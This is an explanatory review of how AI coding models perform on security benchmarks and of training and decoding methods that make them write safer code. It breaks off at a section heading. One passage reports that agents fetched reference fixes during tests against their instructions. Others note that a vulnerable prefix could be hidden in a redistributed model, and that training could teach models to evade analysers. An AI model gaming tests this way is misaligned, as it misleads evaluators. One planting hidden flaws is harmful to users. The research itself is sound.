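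Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes a July 2026 study in which Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report used CyberSecEval and SusVibes to test two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, paid for the study but says that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw. In the League's June table, the same four models scored 15% to 24% in Cursor.

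Kabanov then tried to close the gap with instructions. A reminder to follow security best practice added one to eight points on the SusVibes tasks. Asking the models to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions. Making a model write down the likely attacks before coding raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, though the extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In several cases Kabanov checked, the model's plan included the right defence but its code was still vulnerable.

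### Choosing between two versions

Damie and colleagues designed TOSSS (Two-Option Secure Snippet Selection) so that they could extend it without writing new tests. The model chooses between two versions of a function, one from before a security fix and one from after, labeled A and B in random order. It doesn't write any code. The score is the share of secure choices, so guessing gives about 0.5.

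One pair comes from the networking software MiniUPnP. The old function copied an internet address whenever the source and destination differed (`dest != src`). The fixed function also requires `src != NULL`, because an attacker could crash the program by making it copy from a null pointer.

The researchers tested 14 models on 500 functions in C or C++ and 500 in Java. When the prompt did not mention security, scores for C and C++ ranged from 0.48 for Mistral Large to 0.88 for GLM-5. Asking for the more secure version raised the average by only 0.02 or 0.03, and Codestral, a model built for code, fell from 0.68 to 0.61.

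Claude Opus 4.6 chose the secure version in 86% of the C and C++ pairs in TOSSS, but it wrote secure code for only about 11% of the tasks in the League's June table. The two tests cover different languages and flaws, and random guessing would score 50% on TOSSS. Still, the contrast fits Kabanov's finding that models often recognise a defence they fail to write. TOSSS may also be easier than it looks, because fixes often add a check, so a model that prefers the version with more checks would do well.

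### The newest scores side by side

The table reports functional and secure scores separately. The "Secure" column counts secure programs whether or not they work, while the last column counts only those that pass both the functional and security tests.

| Benchmark | Date | Reported by | Model | Works | Secure | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode's 80 tasks | October 2026 | Veracode | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol | not tested | 73% | – |
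| Veracode's 80 tasks | October 2026 | Veracode | Average of 18 models | not tested | 62% | – |
| Agent Security League | September 2026 | Haynes | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | – | 37.4% |
| Agent Security League | September 2026 | Haynes | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | – | 34.1% |
| Agent Security League | September 2026 | Haynes | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 73.7% | – | 32.4% |
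| SusVibes and CyberSecEval | July 2026 | Lagonsin | Range of four models | 83–95% | – | 24–36% |
| DualGauge, Python | 2026 | Patir and colleagues | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 46.7% | 50.7% | 24.3% |
| DualGauge, Python | 2026 | Patir and colleagues | GPT-5, no agent | 38.6% | 34.5% | 14.8% |
| TOSSS, C and C++ | March 2026 | Damie and colleagues | GLM-5 | not tested | 88% of choices | – |
| BaxBench | 2025 | *BaxBench* | o1 | 62% | – | – |

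### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 scored 68% on Veracode's test but 24% in the League when it ran in Cursor. League patches also have to work, which explains some of the gap but not most of it, since only 28% of the model's working patches were secure.

Differences between the tasks probably matter most. Half of Veracode's tasks concern SQL injection and cryptography, where the safe version is usually a standard call that appears many times in training data. A League task may depend on a rule specific to one project, such as the order of two steps in the Vyper compiler, and the agent has to find that rule in a large codebase. DualGauge's programs are small, but its joint scores are still lower than the League's best, because the model has to guess the expected output format and its program has to withstand every attack in the set.

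Scores also depend on how the code is judged. Ten of the 15 benchmarks that Damie and colleagues compare use static analysers, one of them together with a language model. When Dai and colleagues ran three analysers on the same Python programs, the pass rates ranged from 65% to 99%, a wider spread than between Veracode's best and worst models. Running Veracode's scanner on the League's patches would show how much of the gap comes from the method of judging. Tests that run the code can also give wrong results. Of 120 failed C++ programs that Patir and colleagues reviewed, 22 had failed only because the test environment lacked a library.

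Differences in the prompt explain less of the variation in scores than one might expect. Veracode's prompts do not mention security and the League's do, yet the League's scores are far lower. In both TOSSS and Kabanov's study, a simple reminder about security changed the results by only a few points. A longer procedure, with a list of likely attacks before the coding and a review after it, did help in Kabanov's study. Scores from an agent that follows such a procedure are not comparable with scores from a single prompt.

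The choice of agent can affect scores as much as the choice of model. In the June League table, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 84.9% of tasks in Cursor but 62.6% in Codex, although its secure scores were almost the same. For Claude Opus 4.8, the secure score differed instead, at 20.7% in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code.

Contamination makes these scores harder to interpret. A benchmark is contaminated if the model has seen the answers, either in its training data or during the test. Both are possible with SusVibes because every task comes from a public fix. Some agents found the reference fix during the test and used it, even though their instructions forbade this. Compagna reports that in one run, SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 163 of 200 tasks.

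Endor Labs has since tightened the instructions and the test environment. It also searches each run for signs that the agent copied or remembered the fix, has a language model review the suspicious cases, and removes confirmed ones from the score. In September, Compagna counted 38 such cases for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for Astra. The correction may be too harsh on Opus 5, which might have solved some of those 38 tasks without help. Endor Labs also excludes from the score a small group of tasks whose security tests require details that no agent could reasonably guess. Passing one of these suggests that the agent already knew the answer.

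Memorised answers are harder to detect, and they don't always raise a model's score, because the vulnerable version of a project is usually public too and the model may have learned that one instead. In CyberSecEval, a model that has memorised the original file would reproduce the passage that Meta's analyser flagged. Kabanov found that models repeated known flaws even when public descriptions of those flaws predated the models' training.

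Patir and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by rewording their tasks so thoroughly that the typical one shares under 1% of its five-word sequences with the source. They accept that a model may still recognise the underlying problem. Newer tasks would be a better safeguard, since a model cannot have memorised a fix published after its training ended. TOSSS can add such fixes automatically, but its published scores come from an existing public dataset.

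## Training a model to write safer code

Code models can often identify the secure version of a function even when they would write the insecure one, so missing knowledge may not fully explain why they write insecure code. Security-focused training shows a model vulnerable and secure code and adjusts its weights, or a small component attached to them, to make the secure version more likely. Nearly all published experiments use open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, because outside researchers can obtain the weights and train them on modest hardware.

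### Where the training pairs come from

Training data usually comes from repair commits, which are changes to public projects that fix security flaws. The code before the commit serves as the vulnerable example and the code after it as the fixed one. Since both versions do the same job, the difference between them should be what matters for security.

Many commits labelled as security fixes are unsuitable for training. He and Vechev (2023) checked three existing collections by hand for *Large Language Models for Code*. One collection listed a commit as a fix for path traversal (CWE-22), a flaw that lets attackers reach files outside a permitted folder, but the commit only changed a directory name. A keyword search had picked it up because its message contained "path" and "fix". Other commits repaired a real flaw but also reorganised unrelated code, or relied on a function that exists in only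 one project. The check left 803 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code in Python, C and C++, covering nine CWEs. A quarter of the pairs concern SQL injection. Training on about 19 times as many unchecked pairs gave worse results for both security and correctness.

He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, automated the search for security fixes. They started with 145 million GitHub commits and kept small changes whose messages contained security keywords, which left about 150,000. They then ran CodeQL on each project before and after the commit, and accepted the commit only if a type of flaw had disappeared. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of the projects and confirmed 1,211 fixes. After they removed surplus examples of two very common flaw types and cleaned the rest, 465 examples remained, covering 23 CWEs and six languages.

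The automatic method covers more flaw types, but its data leaves out any flaw that CodeQL cannot detect. Both datasets are tiny, and several later methods reuse the 803 hand-checked pairs, so their models could fail to avoid some of the same flaws.

### Which tokens the training changes

One of the pairs comes from a program that creates a key for RSA, a widely used encryption method:

```python
# vulnerable
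def handle(self, *args, **options):
    key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)
    return key

# fixed
def handle(self, *args, **options):
    key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
    return key
```

An RSA key should have at least 2,048 bits, so the shorter key is a case of CWE-326 (inadequate encryption strength). The two versions of the code differ only in the key length. Ordinary training on the fixed version would teach the model to predict every token in it, including `def handle` and `return key`, so the model would mostly learn to imitate this particular file.

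Security training compares the secure and insecure versions of a program to build a mask. The mask value mₜ is 1 if token t differs between the versions and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each token's loss by mₜ limits training to the tokens that determine whether the code is secure. These make up about 9% of all tokens on average in He et al.'s dataset. Without the mask, the share of secure programs fell from 92% to 80% for the small model StarCoder-1B and from 91% to 80% for Phi-2, another small model.

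Some fixes only add code. In one pair from He and Vechev, the fix for a cross-site scripting flaw passes users' text through `markupsafe.escape` before it reaches the web page. A character-by-character comparison marks the new call in the fixed version but nothing in the vulnerable version, so training would have nothing to discourage. He and Vechev therefore marked the whole changed line in the vulnerable version.

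### A trained prefix for a frozen model

SVEN, the method that He and Vechev trained on their 803 pairs, learns two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, without changing the model's weights. A prefix is a short series of vectors that the model processes as if they came from text before the prompt. The vectors don't have to match any actual text, so training can set them to whatever values work best. The model can use them when processing every later token, so a prefix can influence the whole program even though it adds only about 0.1% to the number of parameters.

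Let c be the property of a training program (secure or vulnerable) and P(xₜ | …, c) the probability of its next token when the model uses the matching prefix. The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

```
L_LM  =  − Σ mₜ · log P(xₜ | …, c)

L_CT  =  − Σ mₜ · log [ P(xₜ | …, c) / ( P(xₜ | …, c) + P(xₜ | …, not c) ) ]

L_KL  =  Σ (1 − mₜ) · KL( P(· | …, c) ‖ P(· | …) )

L     =  L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL
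```

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, restricted to the tokens that differ. L_CT is a contrastive loss, which falls when the matching prefix makes a token more likely than the opposite prefix does. L_KL applies to all other tokens. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to keep the model's predictions close to those it would make without a prefix.

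Suppose the secure prefix gives `2048` a probability of 0.6 and the vulnerable prefix gives it 0.4. Both L_LM and L_CT are then 0.51. If training lowers the vulnerable prefix's probability to 0.1, L_CT drops to 0.15 while L_LM stays the same. L_CT alone is not enough, because probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01 also give 0.15, and a model with those probabilities would rarely write `2048`.

The secure prefix raised the share of secure programs written by CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, from 59.1% to 92.3%, while the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. The model's score on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python tasks, stayed close to the original with either prefix. He and Vechev point out that someone could build the vulnerable prefix into an open model and redistribute it, and that users would have trouble noticing because the code would still work.

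SVEN now matters mainly as the starting point for later work, because the CodeGen models it used are long out of date and its evaluation didn't measure security and correctness jointly.

### Security examples during instruction tuning

SafeCoder, the method of He and colleagues, changes the model's weights during instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on requests and good answers. It combines the 465 new examples with the 803 older pairs. For each new pair, GPT-4 wrote an instruction that describes what both versions do without mentioning security, such as a request for a function that generates an RSA key. The two versions then get different losses:

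```
L_sec  =  − Σ mₜ · log P(xₜ | …)           for the fixed version
L_vul  =  − Σ mₜ · log ( 1 − P(xₜ | …) )   for the vulnerable version
```

L_sec raises the probability of the safe tokens. L_vul, called an unlikelihood loss, lowers the probability of the unsafe ones. L_vul is 1.20 when the model gives the unsafe token `1024` a probability of 0.7, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. The training randomly mixes these pairs with a much larger number of ordinary requests and answers, which use the normal loss, so the same run also trains general skills.

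The researchers tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 60 scenarios and checked the code's security with CodeQL. After normal instruction tuning, 59% to 70% of the programs were secure, compared with 89% to 93% when SafeCoder was included. Without the unlikelihood loss, the share of secure programs fell by 5 points for StarCoder-1B and 12 for Phi-2. SafeCoder also lowered the share of HumanEval tasks solved on the first attempt by 0.9 to 2.7 points. The paper describes the loss of other abilities as negligible, but this drop, though small, was probably not just noise, since it occurred in all six models.

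SafeCoder's gains did not carry over well to CWEs absent from its training data. On these, the share of secure programs fell from 61% to 57% for StarCoder-1B and barely changed for CodeLlama-7B and Phi-2. Only Mistral-7B clearly improved, from 58% to 67%. SafeCoder seems to train models to avoid particular flaws more than to write secure code in general.

### Training on the gap between two versions

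SafeCoder pushes the safe tokens up and the unsafe tokens down in separate steps. Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), a method from 2025, trains on the gap between them. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, give the loss in this form:

```
s(x)  =  (1/|x|) · Σ mₜ · log P(xₜ | …)

Δ     =  β · [ s(fixed) − s(vulnerable) ]

L     =  − log σ(Δ − γ)  −  (ε/|x|) · Σ (1 − mₜ) · log P(xₜ | …)
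```

Here |x| is the number of tokens in a program, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The score s(x) uses only the tokens that differ between the two versions. The first part of L becomes small once the fixed version's score exceeds the vulnerable version's by more than the margin γ. The second part keeps the fixed version's remaining tokens likely, but it has little weight because ε is 0.05.

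With the paper's settings (β = 10 and γ = 5.4), the safe version must be far more likely than the unsafe one to reach the target margin when a fix is short. Suppose two programs of 20 tokens differ in a single token. If the safe token is nine times as likely as the unsafe one, Δ is only 1.1. Δ reaches 5.4 only when the safe token is about 49,000 times as likely, so training keeps increasing this ratio long after the model has learned to prefer the safe version.

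Wang and colleagues trained six models with LPO on the 803 pairs and tested them on 17 tasks from CodeGuard+, a benchmark with both functional and security checks. The average secure-pass@1 (the share of programs that both work and are secure) rose from 61.6% to 67.8%. The effect depended heavily on the model, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gaining 20 points and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B losing two.

### Pairs written by models

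Because usable repair commits are rare, some researchers have models write the training pairs. HexaCoder, a method from 2024, starts with generated code in which an analyser has found a flaw. A stronger language model uses the analyser's report to repair the flaw. If the analyser finds nothing wrong with the result, the original and the repaired program become a training pair.

HexaCoder also trains the model to write a program's imports before the rest of the code, because secure code often needs an extra library. In the web page example, `markupsafe.escape` works only if the program has already imported `markupsafe`. If the model reaches the line that needs escaping without that import, it may be more likely to write the insecure version.

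Synthetic pairs can cover flaw types for which public fixes are scarce. But the analyser both finds the flaw and approves the repair, so a repair that only hides the flaw from the analyser would pass. In the earlier redirect example, CodeQL stopped reporting a faulty check once the program stored `example.com` in a variable, so a pair built from that change would teach the model to evade CodeQL. Synthetic pairs also reflect how one model repairs code, and every model trained on them learns from the same repairs.

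### Learning from test results

All the methods so far need a correct answer to learn from. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. The model writes several programs for the same prompt, and an analyser, a set of exploit tests or both give each program a reward rᵢ. In a common variant, the training then compares each reward with the average r̄ for that prompt:

```
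change in weights  ∝  Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log P(programᵢ | prompt)
```

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that makes a program more likely. Programs with above-average rewards therefore become more likely and the others less likely.

The choice of reward decides what the model learns. Suppose it writes four versions of the function that looks up a user by e-mail address. The table shows rᵢ − r̄ for two possible rewards:

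| Program | Reward for no flaw | Reward for working and having no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Query built by joining strings | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Parameterised query | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Empty function | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Parameterised query on the wrong table | +0.25 | −0.25 |

If the reward depends only on the analyser's result, training reinforces an empty function as strongly as a correct one. Adding functional tests to the reward removes that incentive. Even then, a model trained against one analyser may learn to write flaws that the analyser doesn't detect. Exploit tests are harder to game in this way.

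A reward for the whole program is also a less precise signal than a mask. It raises or lowers the probability of every token, including those unrelated to security, so training requires many attempts to distinguish the tokens that mattered from the rest.

Reinforcement learning struggles to remove flaws that a model repeats in every attempt. If all attempts at a prompt contain the same flaw, they get the same reward, so each reward's difference from the average, rᵢ − r̄, is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Flaws that appear in only some attempts are much easier to remove. Developers can work around this by adding a secure example or a hint to the prompt, but without such help, training could lower the flaw rate while leaving the most predictable flaws in place.

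He and colleagues used only fixed examples in SafeCoder and named reinforcement learning as a next step.

### Using the model's inner layers

A code model passes each token through a stack of layers, but predicts the next token only from the last layer's output. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, suspected that this wastes information about security. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer's internal values to recognise vulnerable code. In four of five models, the probe's signal was strongest before the last layer. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the probe's confidence fell from 0.89 at layer 9 to 0.33 at layer 36. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, showed no such drop.

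Their method, DeepGuard, combines the last four layers and passes the result to a small added network that gives each token a security score between 0 and 1. The average over a program is its score s. Training uses vulnerable and fixed pairs and minimises

```
L_sec  =  max( 0, margin − ( s_fixed − s_vulnerable ) )
L      =  L_gen + w_sec · L_sec + w_KL · L_KL
```

L_sec is zero once the fixed program scores higher than the vulnerable one by the required margin. L_gen is the normal language-modelling loss on the fixed program, and L_KL again keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Training also changes the main model, but only through LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

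DeepGuard also intervenes while the model writes. During training, it builds a table with a value for every token in the vocabulary. A token's value goes up when the token occurs in fixed code and down when it occurs in vulnerable code. The added network scores each prompt once, and DeepGuard then shifts the probabilities of all tokens according to the table, more strongly if the prompt looks insecure.

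DeepGuard raised average secure-pass@1 from 63.8% to 74.8% across five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. SVEN reached 67.0% on the same models. The paper's headline improvement over SVEN, 11.9%, is relative and corresponds to about 8 percentage points.

Training the model may account for little of this. When Huang and colleagues switched off the token adjustment for Seed-Coder-8B, secure-pass@1 fell from 80.7% to 61.5%, about the same as the untrained model's 61.8%. Training had improved that model's security only by supplying the scores and the table for the adjustment. One possible reason is that L_gen covers every token of the fixed program, without the mask that made a large difference in SafeCoder.

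The adjustment lowers performance on ordinary tasks. Seed-Coder-8B solved 72.1% of the HumanEval tasks on the first attempt with the adjustment and 79.6% without it, compared with 77.4% for the original model. A developer can switch the adjustment off for general programming, but on this model that would also remove the security gain.

The probe results also only partly support DeepGuard's design. In the four models where the signal weakens towards the final layers, it peaks well before the last four, which are the only layers DeepGuard uses. Using four layers did work better than using one (80.7% against 73.8% for Seed-Coder-8B), so including earlier layers has some benefit. It is not known whether using the layers at the peak would help more.

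### Adding and subtracting weights

Wang and colleagues use vulnerable code in a more direct way. They train one copy of a model to prefer the fixed version of each pair and another copy to prefer the vulnerable version. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two task vectors, which record how every weight changed:

```
τ_sec    =  W_sec − W_base
τ_insec  =  W_vul − W_base

W_new    =  W_base + τ_sec − θ · τ_insec
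```

The new model moves towards the secure copy and away from the vulnerable one, and θ sets how strongly it moves away. If a weight of 0.50 became 0.54 in the secure copy and 0.48 in the vulnerable copy, its new value with θ = 1.5 is 0.50 + 0.04 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.57.

Subtracting one vector from the other helps only if the two copies have learned different things. After ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 96% of the weights that changed had moved in the same direction in both copies, presumably because both had learned the general style of the training programs. Subtraction would then remove that shared part along with the insecure habits. Training the copies with LPO, which concentrates on the tokens that differ, reduced the agreement to 21%, so the researchers based their method, SecVecCoder, on LPO.

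The table gives secure-pass@1 on the 17 CodeGuard+ tasks:

| Model | Original | LPO only | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 70.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 80.2% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 63.1% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 64.2% | 70.6% |

The two Qwen models improved by 24 and 36 points, and functional correctness rose as well. The 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained only 2 points, and SafeCoder did much better on it, at 79.3%.

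These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose θ = 1.5 for its average improvement, the largest of any setting, on the same 17 tasks that they report. Another 12 tasks, covering four CWEs that were not in the training pairs, provide a cleaner test. All six models improved on these too, by 2 to 39 points. However, each of the 12 tasks accounts for more than 8 points of the score, so the 18-point gain for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B amounts to about two tasks.

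SecVecCoder's results on unfamiliar flaws look better than SafeCoder's, although the two papers used different models and tests. However, on the 12 tasks, SafeCoder scored 19 and 30 points higher than SecVecCoder with the StarCoder2 models. SafeCoder had an advantage because its training data included three of the four CWEs.

Comparisons between methods also depend on who runs them. Huang and colleagues report a secure-pass@1 of 52.7% for SafeCoder on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, while Wang and colleagues report 77.9% on a very similar test. The two teams' figures for DeepGuard on the same model agree closely, at 80.8% and 80.5%. SafeCoder trains on far more data and has more settings to choose, so one team may have trained it better. The 25-point gap for SafeCoder is larger than most of the improvements these papers claim over one another.

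Training a task vector took 0.7 to 1.8 hours on a single GPU, compared with 7 to 17 hours for SafeCoder. The finished model generates code at the normal speed because it has no extra parts.

### Editing a few weights

Model editing limits changes even further, to a small set of weights. Researchers developed it to correct single facts in a language model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, tried it on security flaws with 710 of the repair pairs. Each edit gives the model up to 150 tokens of code before a flaw and the next 50 tokens of the fixed version. One technique, UltraEdit, calculates the change to one late layer directly, without repeated training steps. Another, DINM, looks for the neurons that most influence the answer and adjusts them.

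On the nine CWEs in the data, DINM raised the average share of secure programs from 70.6% to 78.1% across six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and UltraEdit raised it to 75.0%. Some individual results reach the 15% to 25% improvement stated in the abstract, but the averages do not. On 17 other CWEs, both techniques raised the average by about 3.5 points, from 55.0% to 58.5%. UltraEdit's gain there came entirely from two of the six models.

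Changing few weights did not keep the side effects small. With DINM, Llama 3.1 8B solved 24% of the HumanEval tasks on the first attempt, down from 38%. The most striking case is UltraEdit on CodeGen-6B. With the most random sampling setting, the share of secure programs on unfamiliar CWEs rose from 55% to 79%, but the HumanEval score fell from 14.0% to 2.5%. Some of the security gain may come from code that does too little to be attacked, and because security and correctness were scored separately, the results can't rule this out.

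To repair the damage, Sun and colleagues follow UltraEdit with ordinary training on general coding tasks. A penalty discourages the edited weights from drifting back:

```
L  =  L_std + μ · ‖ θ_edit − θ*_edit ‖²
```

L_std is the normal loss, θ_edit stands for the edited weights and θ*_edit for their values just after the edit. The combination, called SafeEdit, was tested on all 91 CodeGuard+ prompts, with SonarQube as a second analyser alongside CodeQL. Secure-pass@1 rose for all eight models in this test, from an average of 44.3% to 50.3%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training on code, because functional scores also rose. SafeEdit also loses much of the speed advantage of editing, because UltraEdit alone takes under two minutes but the training that follows takes hours.

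GoodVibe, another method from 2026, combines editing with fine-tuning. It finds the neurons most relevant to security and trains only those, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*.

### Commercial models

Only the developer can apply these methods to a commercial model whose weights are secret, and gains on models with up to 8 billion parameters may not carry over to much larger ones that have already been extensively tuned. One early public measure by a commercial provider was a filter that GitHub added to Copilot in February 2023, which blocks insecure patterns without retraining the model. According to He and Vechev, it covered three CWEs at the time, and GitHub described it briefly in a blog post without publishing an evaluation.

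Tests by outside researchers give some idea of what model developers' own training achieves. Xu and colleagues gave six recent commercial models the Python tasks from CyberNative, a set of prompts that tend to produce vulnerable code. When the prompts didn't mention security, only 10% to 33% of the answers were safe. All six models improved when asked for secure code, so any security training they had received had not made them write it by default on tasks like these.

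The same study suggests that the models could write safer code than they did when given only a general request for it. Across the commercial models and six open ones, such a request produced safe answers 34% of the time. When the prompt listed the CWEs most relevant to the task, with a short description and advice for each, the figure was 91%. Listing only the numbers and names of those CWEs gave 88%, while randomly chosen CWEs gave 44%. A name such as "SQL injection" contains no instructions for a fix, so the models must already have been able to write one.

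CyberNative measures only security. The improvement was smaller on CWEval, where the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 50% to 70%. That 20-point gain required no change to the weights, yet it is larger than the average gain from DeepGuard, SecVecCoder or SafeEdit on their own tests. For models that can already write the fixes, training may be less about teaching secure code than about helping the model identify when a task needs it.

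## Steering a model while it writes

A model that can already write secure code may only need some guidance to do so. Several methods therefore leave the main model's weights unchanged and intervene while it generates code. They restrict which tokens it can choose, let a second model propose tokens, change its activations, or add security advice to the prompt. SVEN's prefixes and DeepGuard's token adjustment also act during generation, but researchers must first train them for each model.

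### Required and forbidden phrases

Constrained decoding searches for a likely program that contains certain phrases and avoids others. Fu and colleagues, who built the CodeGuard+ benchmark, wrote such phrases by hand for its 91 prompts. Four examples show the range:

| Task | Must appear | Must not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an e-mail address from a database (CWE-89) | – | `+ email`, `format(email)`, `% email`, `'%s'` |
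| Read a field from a YAML file (CWE-502) | `yaml.safe_load` | `yaml.load` |
| Return an array element the user chooses (CWE-119) | `if (i >= 0 && i < size)` | – |
| Save statistics after freeing a block of memory (CWE-416) | – | `buffer` |

Whoever writes the phrases has to know which flaw the code is likely to contain and which function or check prevents it. Fu and colleagues consider an undergraduate security course sufficient preparation. That is probably true for these tasks, but a developer who knows that the program needs `yaml.safe_load` could also write the call by hand or ask for it in the prompt.

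The search keeps 25 unfinished versions of the program, called beams. At each step, it extends them with tokens sampled from the model's probabilities, leaving out any that would lead to a forbidden phrase. It also makes copies and forces the next token of a required phrase into each. It then groups all the candidates by how much of the required phrases they contain and keeps the most likely ones from each group. Without this grouping, the search would tend to drop the forced copies, because the model often gives them low probabilities.

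Even so, some outputs end without the required phrases. Fu and colleagues repeated the search until they had ten outputs that met the constraints, or had generated 100. Across six models without security training, secure-pass@1 (the share of programs that work and are secure) averaged 58%, compared with 46% for the same kind of search without constraints, but the share of working programs fell by 7 to 12 points for four of the six models.

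The method does not depend on a training set of repaired flaws. On the 58 prompts whose CWEs were missing from SVEN's training data, the small model CodeGen reached 44% with constraints, while the SVEN version of the same model reached 28%. All six constrained models also beat GPT-4, which scored 47%. That comparison is unfair because the smaller models had the phrases indicating which defence each task needed, and GPT-4 did not. Putting the same phrases in GPT-4's prompt would have made it fairer.

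A list of phrases cannot guarantee that a program is secure. In the database task, the model could write:

```python
cursor.execute(f"DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '{email}'")
```

This line contains none of the four banned phrases, but Python inserts the address straight into the command, so the line is as open to SQL injection as a command built by joining strings. Adding this form to the list would still leave other ways to build the same text. Banning phrases can also block harmless code, such as a confirmation message that ends in `+ email`.

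Required phrases have a different weakness, because their effect depends on where they appear in the code. A null-pointer check prevents a crash only if it comes before the program uses the pointer, but the search treats the requirement as met even if the check comes too late. A stricter filter cannot simply stop the model at the first unsafe line because, as Fu and colleagues point out, a half-written program that has not yet checked its input may still do so later.

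They also tried MuCoLa, which drafts all the tokens together and then revises them, so it can check the constraints against the whole program. With StarCoder2-3B, two-thirds of the working programs were secure, the highest share for that model. But only 46% of the programs worked, partly because the method did not reliably distinguish `[` from `(`, and secure-pass@1 was lower than with ordinary beam search.

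### A second model that proposes tokens

In co-decoding, a small model trained on secure code runs alongside the main one. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, give the rule used by CoSec+, a co-decoding method from 2025. B(x) is the main model's probability for token x, and S(x) is the small model's:

```
1. Draw a proposed token x from S.
2. Accept x if  a < min( 1, B(x) / S(x) ),  with a = 0.3.
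3. Otherwise, draw the token from B instead.
```

The small model proposes a token, which is rejected if the main model gives it far less probability than the small model does. The rule does not average the two sets of probabilities.

Take the SQL query from the first section at the point where it reads `email = `. Suppose the main model prefers the unsafe quotation mark and the small model prefers the safe `%s`:

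| Next token | B | S | B/S, capped at 1 | Accepted if proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `'` (unsafe) | 0.65 | 0.08 | 1 | yes |
| `%s` (safe) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | yes |
| another token | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | yes |

The rule accepts every proposal here, so the token follows the small model's probabilities. The chance of `%s` rises from 30% to 90%.

If the main model gives `%s` only 0.25 and the quotation mark 0.70, the ratio for `%s` drops to 0.28, just below the threshold, so the rule rejects `%s` every time the small model proposes it. `%s` is then chosen only if the small model proposes it (0.90) and the main model draws it after the rejection (0.25). This happens 22.5% of the time, so the safe token is slightly less likely than the 25% it would have without co-decoding.

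The threshold excludes tokens that do not fit the program. But when the small model is almost certain of the safe token, the rule helps only if the main model gives that token a probability of about 0.3 or more. By this arithmetic, co-decoding helps with flaws that a model writes some of the time but does little to prevent those it writes nearly every time.

Hu and colleagues focus on cases where the small model is uncertain. Suppose its training data included no similar programs, and it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.02. It proposes one at random, and the main model gives that token a probability of 0.01. The ratio of the main model's probability to the small model's is 0.5, so the rule accepts a token that the main model would have chosen 1% of the time. The rule accepts a proposal more easily when the small model gives it a lower probability.

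Their method, CoGate, adds a gate before the rule:

```
c = max S(x)

if c > τ:   use the CoSec+ rule
otherwise:  draw the token from B
```

With τ = 0.6, the gate is open in the SQL example, where c is 0.90, and closed in the example with 50 equally likely tokens, where c is 0.02. A second version replaces c with 1 − H(S)/log|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size and H is the entropy of the small model's distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. If the small model puts 0.45 on one token and 0.40 on another, the first version may close the gate while the second may leave it open, because most of the probability is still on two tokens out of tens of thousands.

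Hu and colleagues tested single interventions by taking unfinished programs written by StarCoder-7B and comparing continuations that began with the small model's token to continuations that began with the main model's own. The small model's tokens helped most with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.1 they did more harm than good, and above 0.9 the small model hardly ever intervened.

On CWEval, the results for six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters average out as follows:

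| Method | Works and is secure, one attempt | At least one such program in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 10.0% | 31.8% |
| CoSec+ | 11.9% | 34.8% |
| CoGate, entropy version | 13.3% | 39.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 12.6 points over CoSec+ is for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the best of the six models, with ten attempts. The other five models gained 2 to 8 points. With one attempt, the average gain is 1.5 points.

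Hu and colleagues chose τ for each model family by maximising the ten-attempt score on a separate part of CWEval, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. On an older test of flaw types from the small model's training data, 38% of StarCoder-1B's programs were secure with the entropy version, compared with 56% with CoSec+ and 41% without co-decoding. The other models did better on that test with the entropy version than with CoSec+.

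Co-decoding doesn't require training the main model, but it does require training the small one, which must divide text into the same tokens as the main model. Running two models also slows generation, and Sun and colleagues note that the result depends on how capable the small model is and how well it handles unfamiliar code.

### Adding a security direction

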